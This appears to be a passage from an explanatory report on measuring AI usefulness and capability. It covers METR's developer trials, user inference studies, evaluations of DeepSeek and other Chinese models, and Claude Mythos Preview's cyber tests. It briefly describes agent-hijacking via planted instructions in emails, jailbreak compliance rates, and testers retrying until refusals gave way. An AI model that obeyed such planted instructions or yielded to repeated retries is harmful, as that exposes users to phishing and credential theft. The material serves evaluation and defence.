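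The researchers, at METR, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

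The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Before the trial, they forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts a 38% reduction.

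To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues used the formula

ln T = α + β · AI + δ · ln F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is chance variation. The term with F adjusts for how hard each task looked beforehand. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks where developers could use AI were, by chance, slightly harder.

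The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time needed. The correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6, both with AI and without it.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the result away and did the work himself. AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew well, and they reported that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

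The developers didn't have to use AI, so any who noticed that it slowed them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues think that overoptimism kept them using it. They may also have had reasons other than speed. Some developers found that the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

The trial measured the effect of early-2025 tools on developers who knew their large, demanding projects extremely well. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster. METR (2025) cautions against concluding from the slowdown that AI tools are not useful in general. The developers' misjudgment may carry over to other settings better than the slowdown, though 16 people are a small sample for either conclusion.

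### METR's follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. When METR (2026) published these results in February, it called them an unreliable signal and said AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

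The results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time by 90% on two of them and by nothing on the other eight, which saves 18% overall. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will show no effect.

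Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they did something else while an AI agent worked on it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure.

The developers' refusals to work without AI show how highly they valued it, but not how much time it saved them. METR's first trial had shown that the two can differ. Checking developers' beliefs about AI became harder as fewer of them were willing to work without it.

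Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure only what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon instead of a week without adding much to her project.

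METR looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check public results of two people's work, and it was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

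### What people infer from a few answers

Users cannot try a system on everything, so they judge it by the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule by which people do this the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

This is the probability that a person who has seen model f's answer to one question, x′, assigns to the model answering another question, x, correctly.

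The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change. The researchers therefore focused on pairs likely to change them, and collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 kinds of task.

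People's inferences followed a pattern regular enough for a small language model to predict. They would be reasonable if made about a person, because someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly add, but the same is not true of a language model. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of players who changed positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identically worded question.

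These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 questions, and it answers them all correctly. Impressed by the second model's calculus answers, she gives it all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 single-variable ones wrong. The second model is more capable, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the first.

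Whether the user is worse off depends on what a wrong answer costs her, since the second model also gave her 100 more correct ones. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a correct one gains, she should use the model only where

b ≥ α/(1 + α)

With α = 1, she should use it whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, she has to be 99% sure.

Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, because people were too confident in it, but the other seven models scored only slightly higher, between 0.381 and 0.392. The beliefs came from a statistical model of the survey responses, not from people using the eight systems. The survey also showed people only one answer before they revised their estimate, whereas real users see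 many.

Seeing more of an AI system's answers helps users most when the errors are easy to see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who observed more errors used the AI less. The paper proposes that people need fewer observations to learn a tool's limits if it fails where they expect it to. A tool that fails on easy tasks and succeeds on hard ones would then take longer to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its users cannot tell in advance where it is reliable.

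Users who rely on the system for an answer may not notice its errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. Users who don't notice errors have no reason to revise their opinion of the system, however long they use it.

### Whether experience helps

In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. It used conversations from one week in February, and those of the longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. Part of this gap arose because the two groups brought different tasks to Claude. The gap was about three points within the same narrowly defined task, and about four when Anthropic also adjusted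 for the model, the type of use and the country.

Longer-standing users also more often refined an answer over several rounds and less often handed over a whole task with a single instruction. This fits the idea that people learn to use Claude better, but does not establish it, because Anthropic compared different people in the same week and did not follow the same people over time. Early users may have been more skilled from the start. Those who got poor results may also have left, which would raise the success rate among those who remained even if nobody had learned anything.

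Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It can tell whether users seemed to get what they asked for, but usually not whether a program later failed or its advice turned out to be wrong. The developers in METR's trial also got what they asked for often enough to believe AI was saving them time.

In that trial, Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help. After the paper appeared online, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the apparent gain for experienced users to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to show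 whether practice helps.

### What many users notice and what they miss

Users noticed the change in GPT-4o quickly because it showed in ordinary answers and they remembered how the model had behaved the week before. They could also compare their experiences, and with 500 million users, complaints from even a small share were too many to ignore. If the update had instead made the model's medical advice slightly worse, each user would have seen a few plausible answers and had little reason to complain.

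Even careful users would have trouble measuring the effect of AI on their own work. The developers in METR's first trial completed about 15 tasks each, so one developer has about a sixteenth of the trial's data, and the uncertainty is about four times as large on the logarithmic scale that METR used. Suppose the average effect was a slowdown of 19%. A developer who kept perfect records and flipped a coin before every task to decide whether to use AI would get a confidence interval from roughly a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. In practice, people don't keep such records, and they choose to use AI where they expect it to help.

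Pooling the experience of many users does not correct a mistake they all make. If a thousand developers each overestimate the time they save, their average will be precise but wrong. An experiment with a comparison group can correct the error, but it takes time. The developers in METR's first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025. By the time METR published the results in July, more capable models were available, and in February 2026 METR still had no reliable estimate for the tools of late 2025.

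## DeepSeek: how rivals study a system they can download or query

A rival company has more money and skill than an ordinary user. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the rival can also study the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of two models, V3 and R1, in the winter of 2024–25. Investors, competitors and US officials then spent almost two years trying to work out how good DeepSeek's models were, what they had cost and how the company had made them.

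### The cost figure and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. In DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which comes from a single multiplication:

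2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek reported the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run, but the $2 is an assumed rental price for such a chip. The company stated that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The total also excludes salaries, since it counts only chip rental. In the last stage of training, V3 learned from the output of an R1-series model whose weights DeepSeek had not yet published, and the cost table has no entry for the computing behind that model.

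Even so, V3 took strikingly few GPU hours to train. Meta used about 11 times as many, 30.84 million on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than V3.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the app store that month, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) calls DeepSeek the first Chinese AI company to upend global stock markets.

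By then the cost figure had been public for a month. Share prices do not show which news investors acted on, so any explanation of the delay is partly guesswork. But R1 made the figure more alarming. V3 had matched models that OpenAI had already surpassed with o1, its first reasoning model. R1 rivalled o1 itself at a thirtieth of the cost, according to an analysis published 11 days after R1's release and summarised in *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A supplier of expensive chips has more reason to worry about a cheap version of the newest product than of last year's. The model's quality had also become easier to check, because few investors can judge a table of benchmark scores, but anyone could install the app and compare its answers with ChatGPT's.

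The $5.6 million figure refers to V3, but some investors took it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and never money, so it was also risky to conclude that good models no longer need many chips.

Some people doubted the reported hours as well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them using general formulas for how much computing a model of a given size needs. It estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing than DeepSeek did. This makes the reported hours plausible but doesn't prove them. Only DeepSeek's accounts would show what it spent on research beforehand.

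*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, claims in hindsight that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but the market reacted to R1 before anyone could know how useful it would be.

### What a download reveals and what it leaves out

A rival that runs the weights on its own machines can test a model as often as it can pay for, which helps it find rare behaviour. Repeated testing can be cheap. In UK AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, so one Opus run would pay for about 70 V4 Pro runs. The downloaded model also stays the same, so the rival can always repeat an earlier test on the same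 version.

A rival that runs an open model itself can do these tests without the developer finding out. It can also keep its test questions secret, whereas anyone who sends secret questions to a closed model has to trust the company not to read them or train on them.

Safeguards are a small obstacle to studying a model whose weights are public. Monitoring, filters and bans on users all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers did not need to, because when V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, they tried again a few times until it complied. By removing the safeguards, a rival can find out whether a model is able to do a task it refuses.

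A rival can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain the model. This may reveal less than expected, since tools that used model internals added little overall in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments.

The weights do not come with a list of the training data, so a rival has trouble telling whether the model was trained on a benchmark's questions or on output from another company's model. A rival also cannot tell from the weights what the developer has yet to release. Readers of the V3 report knew that an R1-series model existed, but they could not download R1 until 20 January.

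Even a rival with unlimited access can underestimate a model if it does not know the best way to set the model up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, and warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

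### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after the release of R1. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that CAISI had tested R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

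The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Another American model performed at a similar level for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

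The gap was wider in the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

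CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the trade site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This is evidence of the disposition CAISI chose to test for, but it doesn't show whether American models repeat their own government's narratives. The result can also depend on the language. In a later CAISI test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

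Some of the comparisons gave the American models an advantage. The security tests compared a DeepSeek model from May with a group that included GPT-5, which came out in August. The claim about cost is based on a single American model, and a comparison with a larger one might have had the opposite result.

CAISI's position is a further reason to treat its findings with caution. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) pointed out that President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which the report called "adversary AI". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". By August 2026 the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).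 Unfavourable findings from CAISI could help to justify those restrictions.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

Some of CAISI's later results did not suit the government, which suggests that the agency was not only trying to discredit Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2.

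CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, within weeks of the model's preview in April. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 Pro did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly.

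To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a simpler version of the capability formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from. It converted ability into points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

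The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between the US and China, with an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis, which shows a fairly steady one. This comparison disputes the trend but doesn't address whether the eight-month figure for V4 Pro is right.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment 22 days later. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards depended on how a request was framed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

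CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. CAISI reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The trade publication TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

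### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models matters to people who defend computer networks. UK AISI treats it as the time they have to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards. The estimates differ by several months:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on a composite of many benchmarks | 4 months |
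| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. It did not count a closed model as better if the scores were too uncertain to separate the two. If it had, the estimate would rise from four months to six. Suppose an open model scores 152 points in April, and the best closed model scored 150 from August, 154 from November and 156 from February. By the scores alone, the open model is five months behind, because a closed model passed 152 in November.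 If the scores are too uncertain to separate 152 from 154, it is only two months behind, because no closed model was significantly better until February.

The gap looks larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. Epoch also expects its method to understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. CAISI used private tests, which may partly explain why it found a gap of eight months and Epoch found four. The leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

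UK AISI measured only cyber abilities, and its range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A long attack also requires sustained planning, and AISI could not tell whether poor planning or a lack of hacking skill had stopped a model. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

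These figures don't predict how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models.

A gap in percentage points can give yet another impression. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the best Chinese models were within about 3% of their American rivals. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are three points apart on one set of mathematics problems, where both score above 95%, and 34 points apart on PortBench, so either side can find a figure that supports its view.

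### Learning from a rival's answers

Chinese companies cannot download Claude, but they can train their models on its answers. Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

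Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies went through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would supply chains of thought to train on. They also allegedly had Claude grade answers, so that its grades could serve as rewards in training.

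As evidence, Anthropic cites matching IP addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. It says it used these data to trace requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans, and that MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are specific enough for someone with access to the logs to check, but Anthropic's post describes the logs without reproducing them, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

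A company that studies a rival's system by querying it also reveals what it wants to learn. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax wanted to copy. A developer can't observe rivals this way when they download its published weights.

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. People also disagree about which uses of the method are wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), business editor at Fortune, places the accusation in a long-running debate about where standard practice becomes fraud. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on R1's output. It objects to competitors who break its terms and use false accounts to reach its models.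 On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against Chinese developers, The Korea Times reports. These agencies can investigate more than a newspaper can, but they work for a government that competes with China.

Even if the exchanges all took place as alleged, it would be unclear how much they improved the Chinese models. Distillation can work with far fewer than 150,000 exchanges, so DeepSeek's exchanges could have helped it considerably. But Anthropic's post gives no dates for DeepSeek's requests and names no model trained on them, so it is not evidence that V3 or R1 was trained on Claude's outputs.

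The answer matters for export controls on chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as proof that these controls cannot stop a country from building models close to the frontier. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that such progress depends in significant part on American models, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Both sides can study V3's weights, but they still disagree about how strong China would be on its own. A later section explains how such disagreement can lead to conflict.

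One possible test is whether Chinese models fall further behind once distillation becomes harder. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and by late November Tom's Hardware had written that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the US government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in that period, so a longer lag would not show which measure had caused it.

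## Claude Mythos Preview: judging a model that few may use

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, about 50 at first. Everyone else had to decide whether to believe Anthropic's claim, which the company stood to gain from, without being able to test the model. By contrast, DeepSeek's rivals could run its models on their own machines, and Chinese companies could at least send questions to Claude.

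### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or security flaws in software. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities rated high or critical on a four-level severity scale, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

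*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, presented Anthropic's technical evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, and attributed the change to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

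The Firefox result shows that the model was reliable, but is weaker evidence of its range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the browser lacked some of its usual defences, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

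Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to fix it before similar models became widely available. Its partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and it offered them and other participants up to $100 million in free use. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, did not require it to restrict the release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most worried by the model's skill at building exploits and combining them into complete attacks. A general release would have needed filters that stop attackers without stopping defenders, who often make the same requests, and Anthropic did not yet have strong enough filters.

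### Why outsiders could not check the claim

When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues described many findings only in general terms. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company had already written exactly that text in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash whether the vulnerability is real or serious. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of informing the software's owner.

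In the meantime, outsiders had Anthropic's summary figures. In April, Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. On 22 May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for a larger sample of 1,752 vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as serious. The samples may have differed in other ways, but anyone who had relied on the April figure would have expected far fewer exaggerated ratings.

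The partners were best placed to judge the model, but Anthropic had chosen them and given them free credits. Anthropic also left parts of its risk report out of the public version. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the danger of misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons.

Anthropic's own staff had used an early version since 24 February, and some of their first impressions were wrong too. In the first weeks, several claims circulated inside the company that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed them up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a person's idea.

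### UK AISI's tests

Reactions to the announcement quickly split. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed it as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Governments wanted independent verification. UK AISI was in a good position to provide it because it had tested AI models' cyber abilities since 2023 and Anthropic had given it access before the announcement.

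AISI published its first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI tested longer attacks with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

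The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that point.

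Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, the institute reported on a newer checkpoint and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table combines both sets of results:

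| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If both checkpoints had a true rate of 45% on "The Last Ones", their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement is more credible because the newer checkpoint also solved the second simulation, which no model had done before.

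AISI's shorter tasks could no longer show how good the model was. Six of them would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a 2.5-million-token budget. AISI could tell that the model was ahead of the earlier trend, but not by how much.

### Two versions under one name

To many people, the results for GPT-5.5 looked like proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about capability, because attackers need time to learn to use a new tool and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some of them. But if the two models were equal, Anthropic's claim of a leap was hard to defend.

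Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, explained much of the disagreement. Some of the comparisons had used the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5, so the people who saw no difference had been right about the version in those tests. Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners a much stronger version on 7 April. Its system card had mentioned that outside testers worked with an early snapshot, but readers who saw only "Mythos Preview" on a chart had no reason to look for that detail.

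Other comparisons used the stronger version but relied on saturated benchmarks, where both models scored close to the maximum. The capability formula from psychological testing, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), shows why differences are hard to see on such benchmarks. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities θ of 4 and 6. On a benchmark of difficulty b = 0, they would solve 98.2% and 99.8% of the tasks. At b = 5, they would solve 27% and 73%.

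Faulty tasks make saturation harder to recognise, because the highest possible score may be well below 100%. ExploitGym, one benchmark in Epoch's analysis, has 898 tasks, and its creators estimated that only 60–70% are solvable. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

The choice of scale affects how large a model's lead appears, as results from XBOW, a security company that had early access, show. In The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a chart of XBOW's tests shows about 11 successes per miss for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. The lead looks smaller when the same results are expressed as success rates of about 92% and 88%.

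### How far ahead the model was

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single cyber index. It then drew a straight trend line through models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, meaning that the line would take about that long to reach its score. The 90% interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

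The intervals overlap, so the lead over GPT-5.5 could be smaller than the gap between the central figures. Anthropic was also involved in several of the tests that contributed most to the result. It created SCONE-Bench, in which models attack copies of programs that manage digital money, and supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch could download the full records of other models' attempts at ExploitBench, but it had only average scores for the released version of Mythos Preview. AISI's simulations, which Anthropic did not design, also showed a large improvement.

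Anthropic faced the same shortage of difficult tests when it tried to measure the model's general ability. It used its own variant of Epoch's general index to check whether its models were improving faster than before. The rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was uncertain.

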